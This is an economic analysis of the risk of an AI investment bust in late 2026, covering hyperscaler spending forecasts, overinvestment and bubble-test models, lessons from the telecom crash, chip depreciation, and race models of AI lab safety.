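AI shares fell sharply twice in the following weeks. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value in a day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed this to fears that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. The S&P 500 fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq entered a correction (at least 10% below its recent high), according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). On November 20, Nvidia lost 14%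 and the Nasdaq 100 was briefly more than 20% below its recent high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Nvidia more than made up that day's loss on November 23, when its board reinstated Jensen Huang. Unless December is much worse, the traders who bet against a burst will probably be right, although the Nasdaq 100's fall could already count as one if the threshold is 20%.

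Forecasts of spending are more common. Wachter and Wachter put the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure at $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. In August, bank analysts expected four of them (all but Oracle) to spend about $860 billion in 2026 and almost $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to 中财网's *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The credit agency S&P expected the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). Morgan Stanley forecast that AI companies would sell $570 billion of bonds in 2026, according to The Spectator Australia.

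| Forecast | Made | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies will have to rely more on debt and less on their own cash (BIS) | January 2026 | Correct |
| $570 billion of bond sales in 2026 (Morgan Stanley) | 2026 | Probably too low: debt for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October, though that count may be broader |
| Five hyperscalers spend $755 billion in 2026 (Wachter and Wachter) | June 2026 | Slightly low: now more than $800 billion |
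| Four hyperscalers spend about $860 billion in 2026 (bank analysts) | August 2026 | Probably too high: the companies' guidance is $720–740 billion |
| "6% chance the AI bubble bursts by end of year" (Polymarket) | October 2026 | Open until December 31 |
| Spending rises again in 2027, to between $1.1 and $1.3 trillion (all three forecasts) | June–August 2026 | Open |

None of these forecasters expected spending to fall in 2027. Predictions of a bust, such as Chatham House's, have mostly come without dates, so nobody can score them properly.

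### A race that leads to overinvestment

In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements called the risks from the AI boom moderate, but by June it was more worried. Its annual report compared the boom with earlier ones that "ended with an eventual reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions" (quoted in Fortune (2026)). The bank warned that disappointing returns could lead to "a protracted investment bust" (Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026)).

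*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, models how this could happen. It assumes that AI companies are competing for a few dominant positions, so each gains from having more capacity than its rivals as well as from serving more customers.

A simplified example shows why this leads to overinvestment. Suppose five equal companies have each invested $100 billion, and customers will pay them $600 billion in total over the equipment's life. Each company's share of revenue matches its share of capacity, so each collects $120 billion and makes $20 billion in profit. One company considers investing another $20 billion. Because more capacity pushes prices down, total revenue would rise by only $10 billion. But the company's share would rise from 20% to 23%, which would increase its revenue by almost $21 billion, about $11 billion of it taken from rivals, so it goes ahead. If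 all five do the same, they spend $100 billion more for $50 billion more in revenue, and each one's profit falls to $10 billion.

More generally, when a company with a share s of capacity invests one more dollar, its revenue rises by

s × R′ + (1 − s) × R/K,

where R is the industry's revenue, K is its total investment, and R′ is the revenue that the extra dollar adds for the whole industry. At the start of the example, the company earns 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2 = $1.06 on its next dollar, while the industry as a whole earns 50 cents. The gap is wider when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract few extra customers, because R′ is then smaller.

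The BIS paper models much more than this and is calibrated with company accounts and disclosed deals. It finds that the industry invests about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, or about three times if demand is less elastic. The socially efficient amount is larger than the amount that would maximize the companies' joint profit, because customers benefit from cheap AI.

A bust is more likely when companies sign leases and order chips before they know how much customers will buy. Committing early gives them a head start on rivals, but they can't easily stop if demand is weak. Debt makes weak demand harder to survive, because a company that borrowed still has to pay its lenders, while one that invested its own money can wait for demand to recover.

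Borrowers in trouble may then have to sell equipment when demand for it is weak. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of chips, its lenders cap its debt at 80% of the chips' value, and the price of chips falls by 20%. If the company owes $50 billion, it doesn't have to sell any. If it owes $70 billion, it must sell $30 billion of chips to repay debt, which leaves it with $50 billion of chips and $40 billion of debt. If many such sales push the price down another 10%, it must sell $20 billion more. AI hardware has few uses outside AI, so the likely buyers are other AI companies, which may be short of money at the same time. In the paper's model, losses from these fire sales grow with debt.

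Circular financing could then spread the damage, because one company's failure reduces the value of its partners' stakes and contracts. The researchers find this more likely when most of these links involve a few companies. The BIS also warns that companies disclose the terms of these deals poorly and may have pledged the same asset to several lenders (Quartz, 2026).

Several of the model's assumptions may be too pessimistic. If six or eight labs stay closely matched, as Amazon's Andy Jassy expects, no company can win most of the market by outspending the rest. Companies also rent compute to one another, so one company's excess capacity can serve another's customers. Borrowers usually repay chip loans in installments from customers' payments. They would have to sell the chips more often after a default or a failed refinancing than after a fall in prices, which would slow the spiral. Most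 importantly, a strong enough rise in AI's productivity could sustain the boom, according to the paper.

If spending is 1.5 times the efficient amount, as estimated, it would have to fall by a third to return to that amount, or by two-thirds if it is three times the efficient amount. But if the efficient amount grew by half while spending stayed flat, the estimated 1.5-fold excess would disappear without any cut. The paper is therefore better evidence that investment is vulnerable than that a deep cut is coming.

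### How productive AI would have to be

Wachter and Wachter, one a finance professor at the Wharton School and the other at the investment firm Point72, begin with the same spending but assume that it makes sense. They calculate that if companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, AI must become about 2.7 times as productive as it was before the boom to justify the investment expected through 2027.

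One such jump would add a total of about five percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. Across their scenarios, the extra growth ranges from 5 to 58 points, and AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy.

Five points is a lot compared with the evidence so far. EIG, an economic research group, discusses a rise in US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. Over four years, the faster growth would add about three points, and AI may not have caused all of the increase. Wachter and Wachter also cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7 points over ten years.

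Wachter and Wachter's method infers what companies would have to believe for their investment to be rational, but it doesn't test whether those beliefs are correct. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that the result also depends on assumptions about market power and the chance of further jumps. The BIS paper offers another explanation for the spending, which is that companies in a race may invest more than AI's productivity justifies. If a third of the investment from 2024 to 2027 were excess of this kind, the implied jump would be about 2 times instead of 2.7 times. This rough calculation assumes 16% yearly depreciation, which reproduces Wachter and Wachter's figure of 2.7.

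Investment could fall sharply even under the optimistic interpretation. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. Companies invest heavily until they reach the new level, then mainly replace what wears out. If $155 billion a year was enough to maintain the old stock, a stock 2.7 times as large would need about $420 billion a year. That is roughly 60% less than the $1,090 billion expected for 2027, and a drop of that size could happen even if every data center paid for itself.

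Spending would fall less if companies expected another jump, or if chips wore out faster than the equipment companies bought before the boom. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that a scenario in which the boom delivers what companies have already paid for, "and then it stops," is "pretty pessimistic." Still, the scenario shows that investment may not stay high even if the technology succeeds.

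### Revenue, shortages and signed contracts

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple test of whether AI investment pays. Each year, revenue has to cover

capital expenditure ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital.

For Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus, with the useful lives assumed earlier, yearly depreciation is about 15% of the original cost and electricity about 2%. To cover these and earn an 8% return, the campus must bring in about 25% of its cost in the first year, not counting staff and maintenance. If the hyperscalers put all $800 billion of their 2026 investment into such campuses, they would need about $200 billion of new yearly revenue. Investment of $1,090 billion in 2027 would require another $270 billion a year. These figures are somewhat too high, because part of the money goes into warehouses and other things.

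The labs are still well short of this, but their revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $45 billion in the first five months of 2026. At that pace, AI could plausibly support the investment within a few years. Cloud companies also have many customers other than the labs, and Alphabet's cloud revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter.

Customers have signed contracts worth about $2.3 trillion with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, according to 中财网. Spread over five years, that would be $460 billion a year, close to the $470 billion that two years of investment would require. But some of those contracts are for ordinary cloud services, and others are with labs that will need to raise money to pay for them. If confidence in AI were lost, a profitable bank would be much more likely than OpenAI to honor its contract.

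Shortages are the best evidence that investors won't cut spending soon. Data centers are nearly full, GPU rents rose in early 2026, and Microsoft trimmed its spending plan because capacity arrived late, not because it lacked customers. The bank analysts expected demand to keep exceeding new capacity in the medium term. But Wang and Chen warn that customers may order the same chips twice during a shortage to be sure of getting them, which makes demand look stronger than it is until supply catches up.

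### What bubble tests find

Wang and Chen propose combining several statistical tests for bubbles with measures of company value, media hype and investment returns. They don't run the tests, but they conclude in May 2026 from a review of existing evidence that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics." They find stronger support for the prices of leading chip and cloud companies than for those of some private labs, AI applications with thin profits, and speculative data centers.

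Two other studies did run tests. Both look for explosive prices, meaning that each rise tends to make the next one larger. A basic version estimates

price this period = constant + δ × price last period + recent changes + random error,

and treats δ significantly above 1 as a sign of a bubble. Ordinary share prices have δ close to 1.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adjust the test for changes in volatility, which can cause false alarms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, address false alarms caused by new technology, which can make future profits, and therefore prices, rise explosively even when investors are sensible. In simulations with a technology boom but no bubble, the standard test detected a bubble in 93% to 100% of cases. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the part of share prices that productivity,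 technology investment and patents could explain, and tested the rest.

| Method | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Standard explosive-price test | Can detect explosive prices in AI shares, but prone to false alarms during a technology boom |
| Test adjusted for volatility (Sarkar and Wells) | Strong signals for Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC in the current cycle; earlier ones for Nvidia (January–August 2024) and Tesla (June 2020–March 2021) |
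| Test adjusted for technology (Chen and colleagues) | No signal for the 2020–2025 AI rally as a whole; signals remain for Tesla and Apple |
| Price-pattern, hype and payback tests (Wang and Chen) | Described but not run |

The studies disagree less than they seem to, since a few shares can rise explosively without the whole market doing so. Chen and colleagues also caution that a boom can itself raise technology investment and patents. Their adjustment might therefore remove part of a real bubble, so the lack of a signal doesn't prove there is no bubble.

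These tests are little help in timing a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble to April 1995 and its collapse to September 2000, so an investor who sold at the start would have missed five years of gains. They date the end of Nvidia's episode to August 2024, but by that November Nvidia's shares had risen to $147, about eight times their January 2023 level. The tests also cover only share prices, so they are not direct evidence of whether companies will cut investment.

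### Warning signs in December 2026

The clearest financial warning is that the hyperscalers' investment now uses up roughly all the cash their operations produce. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed that cash in 2026, while Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports an estimate of slightly less than all of it by Arete Research, a London firm. The bank analysts forecast free cash flow for four hyperscalers:

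| Year | Combined free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 180 |
| 2026 | −64 |
| 2027 | −144 |
| 2028 | −186 |

S&P also expects negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for its group of six, with no recovery until 2029. Companies can sustain this for years if lenders are willing, and the bank analysts saw no sign of distress in the new borrowing. But in 2025 the hyperscalers could have done without the bond market, and negative cash flow removes that protection, their main one against investors becoming less willing to fund them.

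Lenders are already nervous about the weaker borrowers. Reuters reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record on November 5. Oracle's debt has also become much more expensive to insure. These increases are a better warning than the falls in share prices, because both companies must borrow to keep building.

The hyperscalers still plan to increase spending. In June, before any of them had issued formal guidance for 2027, Wachter and Wachter inferred from contracts and other filings that Alphabet would spend $255 billion that year. Alphabet now expects to spend $300 billion. The hyperscalers' long-term commitments also make it hard for them to cut spending quickly.

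The November elections were also a sign of political risk. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data center capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028. Some of those projects would move or open late, and companies could spend part of the money on chips for existing data centers. Even so, pauses on that scale would be large enough to affect the national total, unlike earlier local bans.

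### Interest rates, recession and problems specific to AI

A pullback could begin with problems in the AI industry itself. The labs' revenue might grow too slowly, better algorithms might reduce the need for chips, or states might block construction. A serious accident could lead governments to restrict training. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) adds a "demand bottleneck," in which AI could do more but companies stop investing because the market for its output is shrinking. Shocks like these would hit the labs and their suppliers hardest.

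Higher interest rates would do more damage to neoclouds and independent developers than to the largest companies. The four hyperscalers' forecast shortfalls from 2026 to 2028 total $394 billion. If they borrowed all of it, an extra percentage point of interest would cost them about $4 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the $1.2 trillion they may spend in 2027. A developer that borrows 90% of the cost of a campus would be far less able to absorb the same rate increase.

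A recession would be more serious for the hyperscalers, because it would reduce the advertising and cloud income that pays for most of their investment. The bank analysts forecast that the four companies' operations will produce about $1.06 trillion in 2027. If that fell by 10%, their combined shortfall would grow from $144 billion to about $250 billion. They would have to borrow much more or build less, even if demand for AI had not changed.

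These causes are hard to separate because AI investment now affects the whole economy. It accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the last quarter of 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. A large cut could therefore help cause a recession, which would lead to further cuts. The boom can also raise interest rates. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues explain in *AI and the global economy* that AI raises both demand and supply, which makes it harder for central banks to judge whether the economy is overheating. If demand rises first, central banks may raise rates to control inflation, which would make AI investment more expensive.

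### A range for each outcome

The following ranges are judgments, because no existing formula or model turns this evidence into a probability. The evidence is still good enough to rule out that a pullback is nearly certain or that it is too unlikely to worry about.

| Outcome | During 2027 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall at least 40% from their peak | 15–30% | 40–60% |
| Hyperscaler spending stops growing for a calendar year | 5–10% | 40–60% |
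| Hyperscaler spending falls at least a third below its peak | Under 3% | 15–30% |

A crash in share prices is the easiest outcome to imagine happening soon. The Nasdaq 100 has already been down 20%, and prices can fall on a change in expectations alone. The range for 2029 is close to what Polymarket's odds would imply if the risk stayed constant, but this is weak evidence because the bet didn't define what counted as a burst.

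Spending is very likely to rise in 2027, given the shortages, the signed orders and Alphabet's plans. After that, growth has to slow unless AI becomes a much larger part of the economy. If spending kept growing by 70% a year from $800 billion, it would reach $3.9 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of US GDP. Spending could still rise at a slower rate, however. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted industry spending of several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029, and the labs' recent revenue makes that harder to dismiss than it would have been a year ago.

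The range for a deep cut assumes that if growth stops by 2029, there is a one-third to one-half chance that spending then falls by a third within the same period. The 2023 dip shows that a pause can be mild, but the hyperscalers paid for their investment out of income that year, whereas they and their suppliers now increasingly depend on lenders. Long leases and unfinished buildings would slow any cut, which is why the chance of a deep cut in 2027 is so low.

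The hyperscalers' next results, due in early 2027, could change these estimates. If two or more hyperscalers lowered their 2027 spending plans because customers wanted less, rather than because chips or power arrived late, the chance of a deep cut by 2029 would be well above 30%.

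## What happens to the equipment after a bust

A deep cut in spending would leave behind tens of millions of working chips, along with the buildings and substations that serve them, and bankrupt owners would have to sell. After the US telecom bust of 2000–2003, a few companies gradually took over most of the national networks, while the price of using them fell so far that new kinds of internet business became possible. An AI bust could begin the same way, but the period of low prices would probably be much shorter, because fiber-optic cable lasts for decades and chips lose most of their value within years.

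### How telecom companies built too much

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that telecom investment averaged about 0.8% of US GDP from 1996 to 2003, less than a third of the share projected for AI in the same March draft. Odlyzko found in *What caused the telecom crash* that internet traffic was doubling about once a year, not every three or four months as promoters claimed, and that the internet was still a small part of the long-distance network.

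| Traffic | Share of US long-distance bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% |
| Private lines and other business data | 45% | 40% |
| Internet | 10% | 100% |

If those rates held for four years, total demand would grow by a factor of

0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 4.

That matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth by the end of 2001. Over the same period, carriers increased the miles of fiber fivefold, and better optical equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Demand would have grown about 412-fold if internet traffic had doubled every four months, as falsely forecast, so the industry had built roughly the network that forecast required.

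Much of the fiber stayed "dark", meaning nobody had attached the equipment that sends light through it. According to the Richmond Fed, the glut was mostly in the long-haul lines between cities and much less in local networks. Equipment makers had added to the glut by lending carriers the money to buy their products. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) compares Lucent's loans to carriers with Nvidia's financing of its customers.

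Bandwidth prices between major American and European cities fell by about 70% a year for three years. For example, a 155-megabit line between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and less than $150,000 in early 2002 (Mark, 2002, *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*).

### What buyers paid for the networks

Global Crossing had borrowed heavily to connect more than 200 cities in 27 countries, and investors had once valued it at nearly $50 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 owing $12.4 billion. That August it agreed to sell 61.5% of itself for $250 million, a third of what the same buyers had first offered, according to CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less*. Creditors were to get $500 million in cash and notes and the other 38.5% of the company, worth about $157 million at the buyers' price. That comes to about 5 cents for each dollar they were owed,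 and shareholders got nothing.

WorldCom went bankrupt the same year after an accounting fraud. It had bought the long-distance company MCI for $37 billion in 1998, according to Converge Digest's *Verizon and MCI Close Merger, Creating a Stronger Competitor* (2006), and later took MCI's name.

| Network | Earlier cost or value | Sale | Price as a share of earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360networks' transatlantic cable | Valued at $770 million | $17 million, 2003 | 2% |
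| Tyco's undersea network | About $3 billion to build | $130 million, 2004 | 4% |
| Global Crossing | Nearly $4 billion to build | $250 million for 61.5%, 2003 | 10% |
| MCI | $37 billion deal in 1998 | $8.5 billion, 2006 | 23% |

The 360networks figures come from a BusinessWeek article that a reader reposted beneath Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network*. The MCI comparison is loose because WorldCom had added one large network to MCI and sold another, and because Verizon was also buying a business with many corporate customers.

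A low price didn't guarantee a profit. An analyst told Le Maistre that VSNL, part of India's Tata group, might not make money even after buying at "cents in the dollar," because undersea networks cost a lot to maintain and capacity was selling very cheaply. Global Crossing's new owner did better. The 2003 purchase price valued all the company's shares at about $407 million. According to Lightwave's *Level 3 to acquire Global Crossing*, Level 3 bought the company in 2011 for about $3 billion, including $1.1 billion of net debt. That left about $1.9 billion for the shares. The comparison ignores any money investors put in between the two sales.

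### Few owners, many users

The bankruptcies at first brought in some new owners. The Indian companies VSNL and Reliance became two of the three leading companies in undersea capacity when VSNL bought Tyco's network and Reliance bought FLAG Telecom for $207 million. Singapore's ST Telemedia bought Global Crossing after its Hong Kong partner, Hutchison Whampoa, withdrew. Jander reports in *Global Crossing Moves Along* that some US officials had been uncomfortable about selling such a large network to a Chinese conglomerate.

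In the United States, established companies took over most of the large networks. The local phone company SBC bought AT&T, and Verizon outbid Qwest for MCI (Associated Press, *Verizon completes purchase of MCI in $8.5 billion deal*). CenturyLink bought Qwest in 2011. SBC and Verizon could afford these purchases because they earned steady income from local service, the part of the industry with the least overbuilding.

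About ten years after the crash, four companies owned the networks that had belonged to AT&T, WorldCom, Qwest and Global Crossing. CenturyLink then agreed to buy Level 3 for about $34 billion. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2017) against that merger, only "a handful" of companies had robust national fiber networks. On some routes between cities, CenturyLink and Level 3 were the only two sellers of dark fiber.

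Capacity could still be cheap with so few owners. The Justice Department found that competition between CenturyLink and Level 3 had lowered the price of dark fiber and made more of it available. It objected to their merger where it would have ended that competition, in local service in three cities and in dark fiber on 30 routes.

YouTube is an example of what cheap capacity made possible. *The Next Wave*, a presentation to network engineers, reports that YouTube was exchanging 20 gigabits of traffic per second in February 2006, a year after its founding, and was paying about $1 million a month for bandwidth that September. Carrying that much traffic on lines between New York and Los Angeles would have cost about $232 million a year at 2000 prices and $19 million at 2002 prices. The comparison is rough because YouTube didn't buy its capacity in that form, but few startups could have offered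 free video at the earlier price.

Cheap capacity had helped a startup enter the market, and it also helped Google, which was already rich, depend less on the carriers. Around 2005 Google was buying dark fiber across the country for "pennies on the dollar," according to WNYC Studios' *A Superhighway of One's Own*. It also bought YouTube. Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues measured traffic at 110 network operators for *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic* (2010) and found that between 2007 and 2009 Google moved most of its search and video traffic onto its own fiber and direct connections. Google's share of all traffic between networks rose from just over 1% to more than 5%, and by then 30 networks out of about 30,000 supplied 30% of the traffic.

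The British railway mania of the 1840s also hurt investors more than users. Railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The network roughly tripled between 1844 and 1850, and although yearly revenue per mile fell by 37%, total revenue rose from about £7 million to £14 million. Odlyzko describes the mania as a disaster for investors that left Britain with a very useful national network. About a third of the authorized lines never opened, in some cases because a larger company bought out the smaller company planning the line before it opened. Mergers continued after the crash. In 1854, companies in northeast England, including two that the promoter George Hudson had once run, formed the North Eastern Railway, which dominated the region for decades.

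### From cryptocurrency mining to AI

Cryptocurrency mining is a closer comparison because some of its sites now house AI chips. Bitcoin miners earn coins by doing huge numbers of calculations on specialized chips that can't run AI models. But their sites have substations and the right to draw a lot of power.

Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and emerged in January 2024. That June it signed twelve-year contracts to house AI chips for CoreWeave and expected them to bring in about $3.5 billion. CoreWeave agreed in July 2025 to buy the company for about $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal. TeraWulf, which owns a site where Google guarantees the tenant's rent, also began as a bitcoin miner.

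Mining chips were harder to reuse. People mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum on ordinary GPUs until it abandoned mining in September 2022. CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business mainly on new data center chips, because most mining GPUs had too little memory for large models and exchanged data with one another too slowly. The sites also needed work, since mining sheds rarely have the cooling or backup power that AI customers expect.

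These conversions are good evidence that a power connection can outlast the business that first paid for it, but weaker evidence that the same would happen after an AI bust. Core Scientific recovered because AI companies urgently needed power just as it left bankruptcy, and no other industry is now waiting for sites that draw hundreds of megawatts.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Companies disagree about how quickly to write off their chips. Microsoft and Alphabet had adopted six years for servers by 2023, and CoreWeave also uses six. In January 2025 Amazon cut its assumption for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that the chips last only two or three years, and that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026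 and 2028. The yearly charge on the $5.6 billion of equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus would be $0.9 billion over six years or $1.9 billion over three. Wang and Chen also treat the useful life of data center equipment as an open question.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when a contract for H100s expired, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. He also said it had customers for all its A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. CoreWeave's loans depend on these chips keeping their value, so Intrator has a strong interest in showing that they do.

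Market prices give each side some support. Renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour during the shortage of 2023 and around $2 in 2025. GPU rents then rose by about 30% in early 2026. Prices can fall by three-quarters in two years and rise again when demand exceeds supply. But prices during a shortage are weak evidence of what old chips would earn after a bust.

Part of the dispute disappears when the question is whether a chip is still worth running rather than whether it will repay its cost. Suppose the representative campus earns $2.05 billion in its first year, the 25% of its cost required in the earlier payback example, and newer chips push rents down in step with the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Income would then fall by about a third each year, while electricity would still cost $0.14 billion a year.

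| Year | Income ($ billion) | Income after electricity ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The chips would be worth running for seven years, or somewhat less after allowing for staff and repairs. Over the first five years, the owner would collect $4.7 billion after paying for electricity, which is less than the computing equipment alone cost. Intrator's claim that customers rent old chips is therefore compatible with Burry's claim that the chips' owners are overstating profits. If a slump also halved rents from the start, the rent would stop covering the chips' electricity after five years.

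Old chips are most likely to be used for running finished models, which needs fewer chips working closely together than training does. SpaceX's Colossus 1, which opened in 2024 with H100s, was still valuable enough in 2026 for Anthropic to rent all of it. However, the newest chips are especially good at running AI agents, so older ones may fall behind faster in running models than the 49% figure suggests.

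Location also affects how a failed campus can be used. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that companies usually run models near their users to keep delays short, but can train them almost anywhere. Many of the campuses most likely to fail are remote. Distance from users seems a small handicap for running AI agents, since a signal crosses the country in a few hundredths of a second and an agent may work for hours.

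### Why the site can keep its value longer

In telecom, new optical equipment greatly increased what old fiber could carry. The closest equivalent in AI is putting new chips into an existing data hall. The building and power infrastructure correspond to the fiber, and the chips correspond to the equipment at each end. At the representative campus, the building and power infrastructure make up only about a third of the cost, so an AI bust would leave less lasting value than the price of a campus suggests.

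The grid connection is also the slowest part to replace, and the buyer of a finished site in central Ohio would avoid waiting until at least late 2031 for a new one. The building may hold its value less well, since newer racks can need more than it was designed to support.

Fiber itself has held up well. Google recently agreed to a $1 billion dark-fiber deal with Verizon, and IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon's $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* links the deal to the growth of AI data centers.

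A bust would release many grid connections at once, when few companies wanted them. A buyer in Ohio might also have to take over the site's minimum utility payments. If those were $100 million a year, a buyer who expected the site to sit empty for three years would owe $300 million before earning anything, and might refuse to take the site even for free. Older sites with no minimum payments would be easier to sell.

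### Who could buy, and how long cheap compute would last

The telecom record suggests that the main American buyers would be companies with steady income from another business. The hyperscalers most likely to survive a funding shortage fit that description. Unlike Verizon, whose local networks had largely escaped the telecom glut, they would have built much of the excess themselves, so they might prefer to fill their own data centers before buying anyone else's. That would leave more for lenders, private funds and foreign investors, and it would push prices down further, as in the BIS model of fire sales.

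Foreign buyers would face political limits, as Hutchison did. The US government would probably object more strongly to Chinese control of AI chips than it did to Chinese control of fiber. A fund from an allied country could more easily buy an American campus and leave the chips where they were.

Speed would matter much more than it did in telecom. Global Crossing spent almost two years in bankruptcy, and its cables were nearly as useful at the end as at the start. In two years, new chips would offer about 2.2 times as much performance per dollar. Lenders would therefore want to rent out or sell seized chips quickly, which would favor buyers who already have cash and customers.

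Concentrated ownership of chips might also harm users more than concentrated ownership of fiber. Carriers mostly sold capacity to companies in other businesses, such as YouTube, but several hyperscalers could keep the chips for their own labs. Small developers would have the best chance of getting cheap compute if several owners had spare chips, as CenturyLink and Level 3 had spare fiber.

An AI bust would probably leave a much smaller surplus than the telecom bust did. Between 1997 and 2001, potential fiber capacity grew 125 times as much as demand did. If demand had doubled every year after that, it would have needed about seven years to catch up. AI data centers were nearly full in late 2026. If a slump left half the world's AI chips idle, demand would only have to double once to put them all back in use.

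Even if demand stayed weak, the chips would age. The earlier projection puts the world's stock at about 53 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, including about 33 million bought that year and 13 million bought in 2025. The table shows what would happen if nobody bought any more.

| Useful life of a chip | Stock falls to 33 million by | Last chips retire by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
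| 5 years | End of 2030 | End of 2031 |
| 7 years | End of 2032 | End of 2033 |

After a bust, companies would keep buying some chips and retire old ones gradually. But because so many of the installed chips are new, capacity would hold up for most of a chip's life and then fall quickly. If chips last five years and demand recovers slowly, labs could have cheap compute for perhaps two to four years. After that, they would depend on whichever companies could afford to replace more than half of the world's AI chips at about the same time.

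## Whether less money and fewer rivals make for a safer race

A bust could leave fewer labs in the race and could also make winning less valuable. These two changes can have opposite effects on how much each remaining lab spends. How safely the labs then behave also depends on how much they know about one another and how badly they need cash.

### A contest with five labs

Suppose n equal labs compete for a prize worth V, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The economist Gordon Tullock described contests of this type in 1980. A lab that spends x while its rivals spend Y in total expects to make

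V × x/(x + Y) − x.

It keeps adding money until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. When every lab does this, each spends

V × (n − 1)/n².

| Situation | Each lab spends | All labs together spend |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs, full prize | 0.16V | 0.8V |
| Three labs drop out, full prize | 0.25V | 0.5V |
| Five labs, half the prize | 0.08V | 0.4V |
| Three labs drop out, half the prize | 0.125V | 0.25V |

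Total spending falls in every case. But if three of the five labs drop out because they can't raise money, each of the remaining two spends 56% more than before, since an extra dollar improves a lab's chance of winning more against one rival than against four. If all five stay but the expected prize halves, each spends half as much as before.

The effect of a pullback therefore depends on its cause. A credit squeeze that bankrupts the weaker labs while customers still want AI resembles the second row, and a collapse in expected demand resembles the third. If labs copy one another's methods, so that AI progress tracks the whole industry's spending, both would slow progress. If progress instead depends on the best-funded lab's spending, the credit squeeze would speed it up. A real bust would probably combine a credit squeeze with a fall in expected demand, and the surviving labs would then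 spend more than before only if the prize kept at least 64% of its value.

This contest assumes that the survivors can raise whatever they want to spend, and it leaves out safety spending, the possibility of catastrophe and the price of compute. If that price halved, two survivors spending 0.25V each would each get about three times as much computing as each of the five labs had before.

### Racing to the Precipice

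Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added safety to a model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which later models build on. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI doesn't cause a disaster.

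A team gets 1 if it wins safely, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of

μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. If it chose a higher level, the second team could gain by taking less care and overtaking it.

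In the following example, μ and e are both 1, so a team gains nothing when a rival wins.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Average risk if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous, and so does more knowledge, but the race is safer when skill matters more. If μ doubles to 2, differences in skill decide more races that cutting corners would otherwise have decided. The risk falls from 80% to 60% with five uninformed teams, and to zero with two.

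This supports the idea that a bust would make the race safer by removing competitors, but only on average, because two survivors could be very close. If both knew that the leader was ahead by 0.05, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.05, and the risk would be 95%. Labs do know a lot about each other's released AI systems. However, the teams in this model choose only once, while real labs can respond when a rival slows down.

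### Whether two labs could hold back

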